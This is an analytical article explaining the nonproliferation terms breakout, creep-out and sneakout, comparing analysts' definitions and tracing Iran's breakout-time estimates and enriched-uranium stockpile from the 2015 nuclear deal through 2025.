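# Breakout, Creep-out and Sneakout: Three Routes to a Nuclear Weapon in Nonproliferation Analysis

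## What the three terms mean and how analysts define them

Nonproliferation analysts use the terms breakout, creep-out and sneakout for three ways a state could obtain the material for a nuclear weapon after promising not to build one. In a breakout, the state races to produce the material at sites that international inspectors already visit. In a creep-out, it gets closer in steps, each too small to provoke a decisive response. In a sneakout (some write "sneak-out"), it produces the material at secret sites. The terms appear mostly in writing about Iran.

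### Uranium, inspectors and a promise

All three terms concern fissile material rather than finished bombs, because the material is usually the hardest part to make. A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium-239 or uranium-235. In *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?* (2022), Gary Samore, who directs a Middle East research centre at Brandeis University, calls producing enough fissile material the most difficult technical challenge for most countries. He adds that uranium was Iran's only near-term option because the country could not make enough plutonium.

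Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is a heavier isotope, uranium-238, which is no use as bomb material. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to about 5% at most, which counts as low-enriched (below 20%), while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, tubes that spin uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) at very high speed to separate the two isotopes. One centrifuge does very little enrichment, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them.

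The machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it to weapons grade, so the equipment alone does not show what a plant is for. Samore judged that Iran had been technically able to produce uranium enriched to 90% for many years and had chosen not to.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, but they may still enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its methods, called safeguards, are accounting, cameras, seals and inspections. A facility is declared if the state has reported it to the IAEA and undeclared if it has not.

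Safeguards are much stronger at declared facilities. In *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (2014), James Acton, who works on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought that inspectors would in all likelihood notice the removal of even a small quantity of enriched uranium from a declared Iranian site. He thought secret enrichment plants were harder to detect. Inspectors have to learn that such a plant exists before they can inspect it. The discovery of a secret programme in Iraq led in the 1990s to the Additional Protocol, which a state can accept on top of ordinary safeguards and which gives the IAEA more information and wider access.

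Much of the argument over the three terms centered on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran and six powers concluded in 2015. The agreement limited Iranian enrichment and widened inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran gradually exceeded the limits from 2019.

### An older word from the missile treaties

In the 1970s, before "breakout" was associated with Iran or uranium, American arms controllers applied it to the Soviet Union, which already had nuclear weapons and had agreed to limits on its missiles and missile defences. *Breakout Warning* (Perry 1977), a top-secret study for the US government released in 2025, defined breakout as a deployment of weapons meant to alter the strategic balance significantly. One unmistakable sign would be the discovery that the Soviet Union had widely deployed anti-ballistic missiles.

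The term "breakout" was common in the 1980s debate over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which barred both superpowers from building nationwide missile defences. Some American officials feared that the Soviet Union would first build the slow parts of such a defence, especially the large radars, and then quickly add the rest. In 1988 the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Congress that the Pentagon was not predicting a Soviet breakout. The later worry about Iran is similar, with centrifuges and stocks of low-enriched uranium in place of radars. In both cases, the concern is that a state can shorten the time it would need to finish by first acquiring what it may lawfully hold.

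In Perry's 1977 definition, a breakout might be abrupt or protracted, and it might involve concealment and deception. The term therefore covered both the slow movement and the secrecy that Iran analysts later split off as creep-out and sneakout. Perry also thought that small, drawn-out, low-profile signs would be the hardest to identify and interpret.

In September 2014, Reuters reported from Vienna that strategists had long debated Iran "breaking out", and that some now saw a "sneak-out" at a secret enrichment plant as possibly the bigger risk. Reuters loosely defined breaking out as suddenly displaying the ability to explode an atom bomb, whereas analysts generally measure only the time until the material for a bomb is ready. The term creep-out followed in July 2015, days after the JCPOA was concluded, when Gary Gambill presented it as a third path, and the term as his own, in the Middle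 East Forum's *Nuclear Creepout*.

### Where the definitions part company

Analysts agree that breakout is fast and at least starts at declared sites, but they disagree over whether the state hides it. Gambill describes an open race in which Iran disregards the inspectors and starts enriching to weapons grade at Natanz and Fordow, its two declared enrichment plants. Samore describes Iran racing at the same plants but trying to keep the IAEA from noticing in time, because the United States or Israel might attack before the work was done.

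Whether a state begins its breakout openly or quietly affects how much warning other governments get. If it starts by expelling inspectors, other governments know on the first day and have the full breakout time (the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon) to act. If it begins quietly, they lose the days that pass before anyone notices. A delay of a week or two matters little when the breakout time is a year, but it could use up most of the warning time when the breakout time is a few weeks, as Samore estimated for Iran in 2022.

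*Iran Ain't Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal* (Acton, 2015), published two days after the JCPOA, divides the routes differently, giving an Iranian leadership bent on cheating three options. It could renounce its commitments, expel the inspectors and build the bomb openly; use its declared material and facilities, which Acton calls breakout; or sneak out. In his view, open renunciation is hardly a verification problem, because no inspection system can prevent it and the deterrent is American military force. If Iran expelled the inspectors and then raced to enrich uranium at Natanz, Gambill would call that a breakout, while Acton would probably call it renunciation.

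Michael Eisenstadt (2023), in *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, a monograph for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, uses "overt breakout" for both a dash at declared facilities in violation of the NPT and a withdrawal from the treaty as a prelude to building the bomb. He therefore counts one overt breakout by a member of the treaty, North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and went on to test nuclear weapons. Acton wrote in 2014 that proliferators do not break out, but he meant the diversion of declared material in view of inspectors, which none of the violators he listed, including North Korea, had tried. Both statements can be true because they use different definitions of breakout.

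Analysts disagree much less about sneakout, which uses a secret site that inspectors do not monitor. The name still varies. A Washington Institute paper uses the term "clandestine breakout" for the use of undeclared facilities, and Gambill treats "covert breakout" and "sneakout" as synonyms. Gambill, unusually, thinks the secrecy is meant less to keep the work hidden to the end than to make it harder to disrupt. Samore sees staying hidden as the great advantage, because it would let Iran make enough weapons-grade uranium for a small arsenal before anyone could intervene, whereas breakout estimates usually consider only one weapon.

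A case that mixes these routes is harder to classify. Suppose a state removes partly enriched uranium from a declared site and finishes enriching it at a secret one. The last stage is a sneakout by any definition, but the uranium comes from a site that the IAEA monitors with material accounting and cameras, so the agency might notice the loss even if it never finds the secret plant. Eisenstadt classes this kind of diversion as a form of sneakout that an earlier creep-out makes possible.

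Of the three terms, creep-out has the least settled definition. Samore defines it as a gradual expansion of enrichment capability at declared facilities, under IAEA monitoring. The expansion is open, partly because visible progress gives Iran something to bargain with. Gambill defines creepout more broadly, as a mixture of "activities, both open and covert, legal and illicit" by which Iran would erode the JCPOA's restrictions without provoking serious reprisals. Small-scale cheating would count, as would training crews to restart stored centrifuges quickly. Samore's definition would exclude any activity at an undeclared site, however small and gradual.

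Samore and Eisenstadt also differ on where creep-out leads. Samore lists it among Iran's options for producing 90% uranium, and imagines Iran eventually announcing that it will make small amounts of weapons-grade material under safeguards. Eisenstadt describes a "slow-motion breakout" that gives a state a nuclear option, which it would then have to exercise by breaking out openly or sneaking out. Eisenstadt's account seems more useful, because creep-out mostly brings a state closer to a weapon, and a state that creeps for years may still have to choose between breakout and sneakout to get one.

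### Should everything be a breakout?

Eisenstadt defines "breakout" more broadly than the others, to include sneak-out, creep-out and overt breakout, and acknowledges that this is broader than the usual meaning. He argues that if a definition requires signs that a state is manufacturing a bomb, the evidence may arrive too late for an effective response. He would rather apply the word to earlier and more ambiguous conduct, such as moving highly enriched uranium to a site outside safeguards, so that Iran could not use the ambiguity as cover.

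The case for early warning is good, but it does not obviously require a broader definition of "breakout". Eisenstadt himself still measures "breakout time" only for an overt breakout using declared facilities, because analysts can calculate it from an inspected stockpile and a known number of centrifuges. A breakout time for a secret plant of unknown size would be a guess. If "breakout" covers every route but "breakout time" covers only one, readers can easily take a reassuring figure for the declared plants as applying to the whole programme. Using "breakout" only for the race at declared sites avoids that confusion.

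These four analysts' definitions reflect the arguments they were making. In 2014 Acton wanted American negotiators to make concessions on centrifuge numbers in return for more transparency, and a sharp contrast between breakout and sneakout supported that argument. Gambill was criticizing the JCPOA for leaving gaps that the two standard scenarios did not reveal. Samore wanted to show that a breakout was not Iran's most likely course, and Eisenstadt wanted red lines that governments could enforce early.

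The three routes differ mainly in whether the site is declared, whether the state intends others to see what it is doing, and how fast it moves.

| | Is the site declared? | Is the act meant to be seen? | How fast is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Yes | Yes for Gambill; not until it is too late for Samore | As fast as the state can manage |
| Creep-out | Yes for Samore and Eisenstadt; not always for Gambill | Mostly, though Gambill includes covert steps | Slow, at a pace that other states will tolerate |
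| Sneakout | No | No, at least until the work is hard to stop | No fixed pace, though Samore expects a secret plant to take years to build |

The status of the site mainly distinguishes sneakout from the other two, and speed distinguishes breakout from creep-out. Visibility is a poor way to tell the terms apart, as analysts' disagreement over breakout shows. Creep-out also depends on what the state's adversaries will tolerate. The same rise in enrichment level might be tolerated as one more step in one year and lead to an attack in another.

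### Analysts' terms and legal ones

The three terms have no legal standing. The NPT does not sort violations into breakouts and sneakouts, and the IAEA's governing body bases a finding of non-compliance on whether a state kept its safeguards obligations. A sneakout can be a violation long before the state has any weapons-grade uranium. Acton points out that Iran should have declared the Fordow plant, in a mountain near Qom, when it began work there, but it did not do so until September 2009. A creep-out in Samore's sense may exceed the limits of a separate deal like the JCPOA without breaking any NPT rule, since the treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment. A state can also leave the treaty lawfully, because the NPT permits withdrawal in "extraordinary" circumstances.

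Even the NPT's central prohibition is open to interpretation. The treaty forbids its non-nuclear members to manufacture nuclear weapons, but Eisenstadt notes that some scholars read this as allowing them to make the components. The JCPOA addressed this by explicitly banning certain weapons-related activities, though Eisenstadt doubts that anyone could verify Iran's compliance.

Breakout is easily confused with latency and hedging, both of which Eisenstadt defines. Latency is the capability to develop nuclear weapons, whether or not the state intends to, so a state can be latent for decades without breaking out. Hedging is the strategy of keeping that capability ready as an option, which a state abandons when it breaks out. Creep-out is closer to hedging than breakout is. Samore describes Iran's gradual advance after 2018 as creeping out, which refers to the method. In Eisenstadt's account,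 the purpose of that advance was hedging, a strategy Iran adopted after the exposure of its secret work in 2009.

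## Breakout: how the time was calculated and why the Iran deal aimed at one year

Breakout is the only one of the three routes for which analysts routinely estimate the time required. American officials promoting a deal with Iran and critics opposing it both cited these estimates during the negotiations of 2013 to 2015.

### The calculation

Analysts measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). The unit covers both the work that a batch of weapons-grade uranium requires and the work that a centrifuge delivers in a year, so the estimate is simple:

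*breakout time = separative work still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × yearly output of each) + set-up time*

Set-up time is the time a state needs to get all its centrifuges working towards weapons-grade uranium, for example by reinstalling those in storage. The simplest estimates leave it out.

In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015), Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, writes that producing enough material for one weapon from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU). Iran was then running about 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges, its first and least capable model, and Heinonen assumed that each produced 1 SWU a year. Dividing 5,000 SWU by 9,000 SWU a year gives his estimate of six to seven months. But Iran also had several tonnes of uranium hexafluoride (UF6) enriched to 3.5%, and he estimated that starting from this material would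 take three months.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% comes at the bottom of the scale, so uranium at 3.5% is closer to 90% than it looks. Samore puts about 75% of the work below 4.5% and about 90% below 20%. Enrichment mostly means removing uranium-238, and only about 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. If none of those 7 were lost, a plant would have to remove roughly 840 of the other atoms to reach 4.5%, and about 150 more to reach 90%. Counting atoms is not the same as counting SWU, but it shows where the effort goes. By Samore's figures, one weapon takes about 1,000 kg of low-enriched UF6 as starting material, 200 kg at 20%, or 60 kg at 60%.

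### From the deal's limits to a number of months

The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, published in April 2015 after talks in Lausanne, set out the main limits that the JCPOA adopted three months later. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, all of them IR-1s. For ten years only 5,060 of these would enrich uranium, all at Natanz. For fifteen years Iran would not enrich above 3.67%, would not enrich at all at Fordow, and would keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, down from about 10,000 kg.

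Those limits allow a rough estimate of the breakout time. A stock of 300 kg is about 30% of the 1,000 kg needed for one weapon. Enriching uranium to 3.67% takes somewhat less than Samore's 75% of the work, so the stock saves about a fifth of the total and leaves about 4,000 SWU to do. Heinonen put the average output of an IR-1 at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year, so 5,060 machines would produce 3,800 to 5,060 SWU a year. Breakout would then take about nine and a half months at the higher output and a little over twelve at the lower. This estimate ignores set-up time and breakdowns, and it assumes that the plant works as efficiently at high enrichment as at low.

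Neither limit alone would have been enough to keep the breakout time at one year. With 1,000 kg of low-enriched uranium in stock, Iran would have needed less than four months using the same 5,060 centrifuges. With 300 kg in stock but all of its roughly 18,000 IR-1s running, it would have needed less than three months.

The calculated breakout time depends heavily on the output per machine, which was disputed. In the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* (2015), Heinonen and Simon Henderson reported that the United States had used 0.9 to 1 SWU and Iran 0.66. They preferred 1.3, which gave a breakout time of seven or eight months. They based this figure on a 2014 statement by the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation that IR-1s "yield less than 2 SWUs" in practice. They presumed that he was counting by the weight of UF6, and converted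 2 to 1.3. But he had said less than 2, so 1.3 is an upper limit, not an average. IAEA data showed the machines only occasionally reaching 1 SWU or slightly better.

| Assumed output of one IR-1 (SWU a year) | Where the figure comes from | Rough breakout time with 5,060 IR-1s and 300 kg in stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | Tehran | 14 months |
| 0.75 | Low end of Heinonen's range | 12 to 13 months |
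| 1.0 | High end of Heinonen's and Washington's ranges | 9 to 10 months |
| 1.3 | Heinonen and Henderson | 7 months |

Washington's own range gives only nine and a half to ten and a half months by this arithmetic, so the official estimate of a year must have rested on something more. *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, explains that the official estimate assumed the Natanz plant's existing layout, which was not optimised for highly enriched uranium. Outside estimates also differ. Einhorn (2014), in *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran*, cites an estimate of twelve months for 6,000 IR-1s and 500 kg of 3.5% UF6, made by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, with centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia. Heinonen got seven to eight months for 6,500 IR-1s and the same stock. The extra 500 machines explain less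 than a month of the difference. The rest presumably comes from different expectations about how smoothly a breakout, which Iran had never attempted, would go.

Sources also differ on what the 25 kg for one weapon refers to. Samore means 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which contains 22.5 kg of uranium-235. In the Belfer chapter, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of enriched metal. The chapter is closer to the official usage, because the IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kg of contained uranium-235. The two amounts differ by about a tenth, or roughly a month in a one-year estimate. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, adds that the figure is not the minimum needed for a bomb, though writers often suppose it is. The IAEA uses it to plan inspections, and it allows for losses in manufacturing.

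### Why a year

The White House put Iran's breakout time before the deal at two to three months and promised that the deal would keep it at a year or more for at least ten years. American negotiators had guidance to seek one year and hold it for a decade or more, according to a former US nuclear official in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb*. The British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called a year the "key red line", as the Wisconsin Project's *What does a one year breakout really mean* reports. The assumption was that a year would be long enough to detect a violation, impose new sanctions and, if those failed, attack before Iran had enough material for a bomb.

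Einhorn, a former State Department official, gave the fullest version of the reasoning. He argued that action through the IAEA's board and the UN Security Council, followed by new sanctions, could take many months, and that military force would have much more legitimacy if governments had tried those steps first. He did not conclude from this that the breakout time had to be a year. Outside experts were discussing six to twelve months, and he thought no length was definitely right, because the real aim was to deter Iran from starting. If Iran expected early detection and a severe response, a shorter breakout time might be enough.

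Heinonen splits breakout time into the time to detect a violation and the time to act on it. If Iran did not try to hide the violation, he thought the IAEA would notice within two weeks at worst, and its board would need another week or two to take formal action. That would leave about eleven months of a one-year breakout time. If Iran did try to hide it, inspectors might depend on environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyse. Repeat samples and Iran's explanations would take at least another month. That would leave about nine months, not counting any delay in national capitals. *The Iran Time Bomb*, a 2015 op-ed that Heinonen wrote with Michael Hayden and Ray Takeyh, warned that US intelligence agencies might need months to validate the evidence before anyone took a case for action to the president.

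Other critics thought a year was longer than necessary. Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, pointed out that the United States could launch air strikes within days, and saw little practical difference between breakout times of six, 12 and 24 months. In an early 2015 article for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Gambill questioned whether diplomats could talk a government out of building a bomb once it was already racing to do so. He suggested that the prospect of a prompt attack might deter Iran better than that of long deliberation. He also quoted Samore, who had worked on weapons of mass destruction in Obama's White House, as saying that the administration needed the one-year figure to persuade Congress and US allies to accept the deal.

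How much breakout time is needed depends on the planned response. A few weeks may be enough for bombing, while a year could be barely enough for sanctions, which have to cause economic harm before they work. The United States wanted time to try sanctions first, so a year is a reasonable target, although the figure was a political choice that no one had calculated.

### The planned decline

The one-year breakout time was never meant to be permanent. From year 11, the JCPOA let Iran replace its IR-1s with better machines, on a schedule that the parties kept confidential until the Associated Press obtained it in 2016. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) calculated from the schedule that by the end of year 13, in 2029, Iran would have 2,500 to 3,500 centrifuges of two more advanced types and a small number of its most advanced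 ones. Together they would deliver about 14,600 SWU a year, roughly three times the output of the 5,060 IR-1s. Dividing twelve months by three gave a breakout time of four months.

The institute had earlier estimated six months, and it acknowledged that simple scaling might underestimate the time. The estimate did not fall further because the limits on stock and enrichment level would still have applied until year 15. In the Belfer chapter, some contributors expected a breakout time of two to three months at year 15, as before the deal, while others expected only a few weeks if Iran perfected its best machines.

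Obama was blunter in an April 2015 interview (transcript in Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework*). He said a "more relevant fear" was that by years 13 to 15 breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero". The Times of Israel reported that the State Department walked the remark back. Obama defended the deal by arguing that a later president would have the same military options and would know far more about the programme. Nobody could test these forecasts, because the United States left the deal in its third year.

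### What the number leaves out

One weapon's worth of uranium would be little use to Iran. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) finds that Iran would be highly unlikely to risk sanctions and attack for a single untested bomb. A state that wanted several would need more material and more time. Gambill therefore distinguishes "nominal" breakout time, the time needed to produce enough material for one weapon, from "effective" breakout time, the time needed to produce enough to be reasonably sure of a usable weapon. A state that tested one bomb would need at least a second to deter anyone, and a third if the test failed.

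Breakout time also excludes the time needed to build the weapon itself. The Arms Control Association cites former US officials who thought this could take about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 that put it at about two years. So a country that a politician describes as two months from a bomb may need several times longer. Breakout time leaves this step out because a state can build the weapon in small workshops that are much harder to find than an enrichment plant. Once the uranium has left a declared site, other governments may not know where to look or what to bomb.

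Those omissions make the danger look closer than it is, but leaving out idle centrifuges makes it look more distant. The JCPOA put Iran's surplus machines into monitored storage rather than destroying them. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that if Iran reinstalled its roughly 1,000 stored IR-2m centrifuges, each about four times as productive as an IR-1, breakout time would drop from twelve months to seven. It thought Iran would probably reinstall them in a breakout. Gambill noted that North Korea, the only country where anyone had tried to disable nuclear equipment reversibly, had undone many of the steps faster than expected.

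Gambill had a similar worry about the stock limit, because Iran would have to keep getting rid of the low-enriched uranium it produced. It could stop doing so and blame a technical fault or a shipping delay. By Einhorn's figures, 4,000 IR-1s make about 1,100 kg of 3.5% UF6 a year, so 5,060 would make about 1,400 kg. Iran could go from 300 kg to enough starting material for a weapon in about six months, and its breakout time would then be under four months. The IAEA would see the stock growing, but other governments would have to decide whether a claimed shipping delay was grounds for a crisis.

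The most serious omission is secret sites. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, US intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to build nuclear weapons, it would more likely use secret facilities. A one-year breakout time therefore measured the route they thought Iran was less likely to take.

Defenders of the measure reply that it was a yardstick for comparing limits and not a forecast of what Iran would do. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* calls breakout timelines "usefully quantitative" because they let people compare scenarios, while warning against taking them too far. The former official in *Defense One* compares the variables to sliders: negotiators could allow more centrifuges if they cut the stock, and still see whether Iran ended up closer to a bomb or further away. Without a common measure, it is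 hard to say whether 6,000 centrifuges with 500 kg is a better deal than 2,000 with 1,500 kg. (In the estimates that Einhorn cites, they are about equal.)

This reply is convincing when breakout time is used to compare having the deal with not having it. If every IR-1 were 30% more productive than Washington thought, breakout time would be shorter in both cases, and the deal would still lengthen it several times over. But officials also treated one year as the minimum a good deal had to meet, and for that purpose the absolute number matters. A 30% error would reduce twelve months to about nine. War on the Rocks published a complaint that breakout had become the "one defining metric of a good deal", when monitoring and the investigation of Iran's past weapons work mattered too.

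A short breakout time also does not show that a state is about to break out. In the run-up to the deal, Crisis Group observed that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for about four years, yet Iran had not tried to break out.

### North Korea, and the trouble with long warnings

North Korea does not fit well with the idea that governments mainly need time. Its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon were declared, and IAEA inspectors were on site until North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day, although the treaty requires three months' notice. It then separated plutonium at Yongbyon and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, more than three years after the announcement.

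Other governments knew on the first day and had more than three and a half years before North Korea's test. They held talks and imposed some penalties, but they did not prevent the test. Attacking North Korea would have risked a war, and Seoul was within range of its artillery. Iran in 2015 had no equivalent protection, so the North Korean case does not show that a year of warning about Iran would have been useless. It does support Einhorn's view that the length of warning matters less than whether the state believes others will act on it.

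### When breakout is quicker than the inspectors

If the breakout time is only a few weeks, a state might complete a breakout between two inspections, without any warning. As Moore explains, the IAEA aims to inspect often enough that a state cannot divert a significant quantity between visits. But according to the IAEA guidance quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection*, the agency sets the interval largely by how long a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon components. That time is separate from how long an enrichment plant would need to produce the material.

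*Iran on nuclear brink* (2022) quotes the US envoy Robert Malley warning that Iran could make enough fuel for a bomb "before we could know it". By then, Samore notes, the IAEA still had regular access to Iran's enrichment plants but no longer had the daily access that the JCPOA had required. Jonathan Ruhe had argued in The Hill's *How Iran's nuclear breakout easily could become a 'sneakout'* (2019) that enough advanced centrifuges could turn a breakout into an undetectable sneakout.

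Ruhe is right that such a breakout would share the main advantage of a sneakout, since the state would have its material before anyone could intervene. But it would still take place at a declared site, and Iran would have to gamble that no inspector arrived unannounced before the next scheduled visit. When inspectors did return, they would either find signs of what had happened or be refused entry. Iran would then have enough uranium for one weapon but no finished weapon, and perhaps a year of work ahead of it with other governments fully alert. More frequent visits and continuous monitoring can largely close this gap, because the IAEA already knows which buildings to watch.

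## Creep-out: gradual expansion that avoids a decisive response

Iran's breakout time fell to a few weeks over about three years, through steps that Iran mostly announced beforehand. In 2015, Gambill had predicted a creep-out, but he expected it to happen while Iran remained in the nuclear deal. Most of the expansion came after the United States had left the deal.

### Gambill's argument

In a Middle East Forum article, Gambill assumed that Iran would treat the JCPOA as it had treated earlier obligations, complying only as much as it needed to avoid unacceptable consequences. He thought this minimum would be low under the deal, because the other parties could reimpose sanctions only through a Security Council resolution restoring the UN's sanctions, and nobody would risk the whole deal over a small breach. He quoted Robert Satloff of the Washington Institute, who foresaw "no punishments for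 anything less than a capital crime". Loose wording would also let Iran defend many breaches as its own reading of the text. If small gains went unpunished, they would add up, and Iran could end up well under a year from a weapon's worth of uranium while still officially complying.

One of his examples was the 300 kg cap on low-enriched uranium. He imagined that about 100 kg above the cap would always be awaiting dilution or sale and still recoverable, and that the excess might sometimes reach 200 kg. He estimated that starting a breakout at such a peak would save Iran about a month. That is about right for an excess of 100 kg. The permitted 300 kg saves roughly 1,000 SWU, so another 100 kg would save about a third of that, or a month's work for 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. An extra 200 kg would save nearly two months.

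His other example was the stored centrifuges. Analysts estimated that Iran would need between a few and several months to restart a useful number of them, and Iran could shorten that time by training crews and modernising equipment, which the deal did not explicitly forbid. Gambill was probably wrong to think that the official one-year estimate ignored all the stored machines. Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (2020), write that the US Department of Energy allowed for restarting stored IR-1s and left out only the IR-2ms.

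The weakest part of Gambill's argument is the claim that the gains would add up. Governments that overlook an extra 100 kg of uranium can still object when the total reaches 500 kg. His argument depends on governments judging each breach separately and never considering the total.

### While the deal held

In the deal's first year, Iran twice exceeded its limit of about 130 tonnes of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on unenriched uranium and produce plutonium. In February 2016 inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes. Iran shipped out 20 tonnes, and a US official said it had made no effort to hide anything, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. The IAEA's quarterly report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) put the stock at 130.1 tonnes in November. The agency's director general had raised the matter with the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation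 six days earlier. Iran then shipped out 11 tonnes, which the IAEA verified at their destination in December.

As Gambill would have expected, nobody punished Iran for either overrun. Murphy (2016), in *Iran once again exceeds a nuclear deal limit*, even called the threshold a "soft limit". But Iran exceeded the limit by less than 0.1 per cent the second time, and each time it ended up with less heavy water than before.

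The uranium cap is a better test. In *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (2016), Albright and Stricker reported that the Joint Commission, the body through which the parties managed the deal, had secretly exempted some low-enriched uranium from the cap. An official told them that some Iranian facilities would otherwise not have complied when the deal took effect in January 2016. Albright and Stricker worried that secret decisions would let Iran gradually weaken the deal. The parties published the documents that December, and RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016) reported that some of the uranium was in leftover waste and that the parties had classed it as unrecoverable. In January 2017 the Joint Commission (2017) also agreed not to count uranium stuck in the equipment of a fuel-powder plant, provided that Iran flushed the equipment under IAEA verification and built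 nothing that could recover the uranium for 15 years.

Gambill was right that the terms would be relaxed, but all the parties, including the United States, agreed to relax them. The uranium in question would also have been hard to use in a breakout, whereas his example required uranium that Iran could recover quickly.

Iran's gains did not accumulate either. The Iran Primer's *Timeline* gives Iran's stock as 101.7 kg in February 2017 and 96.7 kg that November, counting only the uranium. The 300 kg cap is a weight of UF6, equivalent to 202.8 kg of uranium, so Iran was using about half its allowance. Samore reports that Iran carried out the required reductions until the US withdrawal in May 2018 and kept to the limits for nearly a year afterwards. This does not refute Gambill, who was writing about a period of ten to fifteen years, and inspection reports would not necessarily show whether Iran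 was training crews to restart centrifuges.

### Announced steps, 2019 to 2025

In May 2019 Iran announced that it would exceed one limit every two months, but would reverse these steps if the remaining parties delivered sanctions relief. Albright and Burkhard record that on 1 July the IAEA reported a stock of 205.0 kg of enriched uranium, 2.2 kg over the cap. A week later it reported that Iran was enriching up to 4.5%, above the 3.67% limit. Iran was enriching uranium with advanced centrifuges by September and at Fordow by November. Its stock reached 1,020.9 kg of uranium in February 2020, all of it enriched to below 5%.

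The steps then became larger. *The Iranian Nuclear Crisis* (Davenport, 2022) dates the change to December 2020, when Iran's parliament passed a law requiring faster expansion and less IAEA access. Israel had assassinated the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November. Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February. In April, days after an explosion at Natanz, it began enriching to 60%, which no other state without nuclear weapons was doing.

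The IAEA estimated Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium at 2.4 kg in May 2021, according to the defence publisher Janes. A year later it was 43.1 kg, according to Dawn's *IAEA accuses Iran of enriching uranium over 'deal limit'*. Ford (2025), in *Snapping Back and Looking Forward*, puts it at over 142 kg in May 2024. That December, Iran changed its operations at Fordow and raised production there to more than 34 kg a month. By 17 May 2025, the date of the IAEA's last stock figures before the June strikes, Iran had 408.6 kg. Norman (2025), in *Iran Builds Up Near Weapons-Grade Uranium Stockpile Despite Nuclear Talks*, reports that this was enough for ten weapons by an IAEA measure.

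The expansion fits Samore's definition of creep-out better than Gambill's, because Iran acted openly and at declared plants. But Gambill's point about penalties held up better after 2019 than before, because restoring UN sanctions was too drastic a penalty to use even against a large breach. When Iran began enriching to 60%, Britain, France and Germany threatened to restore the sanctions but held back, Samore writes, for fear of upsetting the talks on reviving the deal.

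### How short the breakout time became

Albright and Burkhard estimated Iran's breakout time at 3.8 months in late February 2020, down from about twelve months under the nuclear deal. By September, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium had doubled, yet The Iran Primer still estimated three to four months. Once a state has enough low-enriched uranium for one weapon, adding more does little to shorten the time to the first weapon, though it helps with the second. Breakout time fell steeply later, when Iran had uranium enriched to 60% and larger numbers of advanced centrifuges.

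Estimates of Iran's breakout time in 2022 varied. The Arms Control Association gave a worst case of under ten days in mid-2022, and Samore gave a few weeks in August. Davenport, the association's director of nonproliferation policy, gave fewer than seven days for November. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, chose zero because they thought Iran could make a nuclear explosive from its 60% enriched uranium without enriching it further. But a year later, *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2023), from Albright's own Institute for Science and International Security, gave 12 days.

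Breakout time almost certainly did not rise as the stock grew, even though these estimates, placed in order, show an increase. The differences between them come from the analysts' assumptions. The fall from a year to somewhere between days and weeks is well supported, but the difference between seven days and twelve means little.

| | All enriched uranium (kg of uranium) | Of which about 20% | Of which about 60% | Breakout estimates for that year |
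|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 1,021 | none | none | 3.8 months (Albright and Burkhard) |
| May 2021 | 3,241 | 62.8 | 2.4 | – |
| May 2022 | 3,809 | 238.4 | 43.1 | A few weeks (Samore, August); under seven days (Davenport, November) |
| May 2024 | over 6,200 | over 751 | over 142 | About a week (Arms Control Association) |
| May 2025 | 9,248 | 274.5 | 408.6 | – |

Samore understated Iran's 2022 stock of 60% enriched uranium by comparing the weight of the uranium alone, 43 kg, with the 60 kg of UF6 needed for a weapon. He concluded that Iran had about two-thirds of what it needed. Measured as UF6, the stock weighed about 64 kg, so Iran already had enough starting material for one weapon.

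### Leverage, a hedge or a slow breakout

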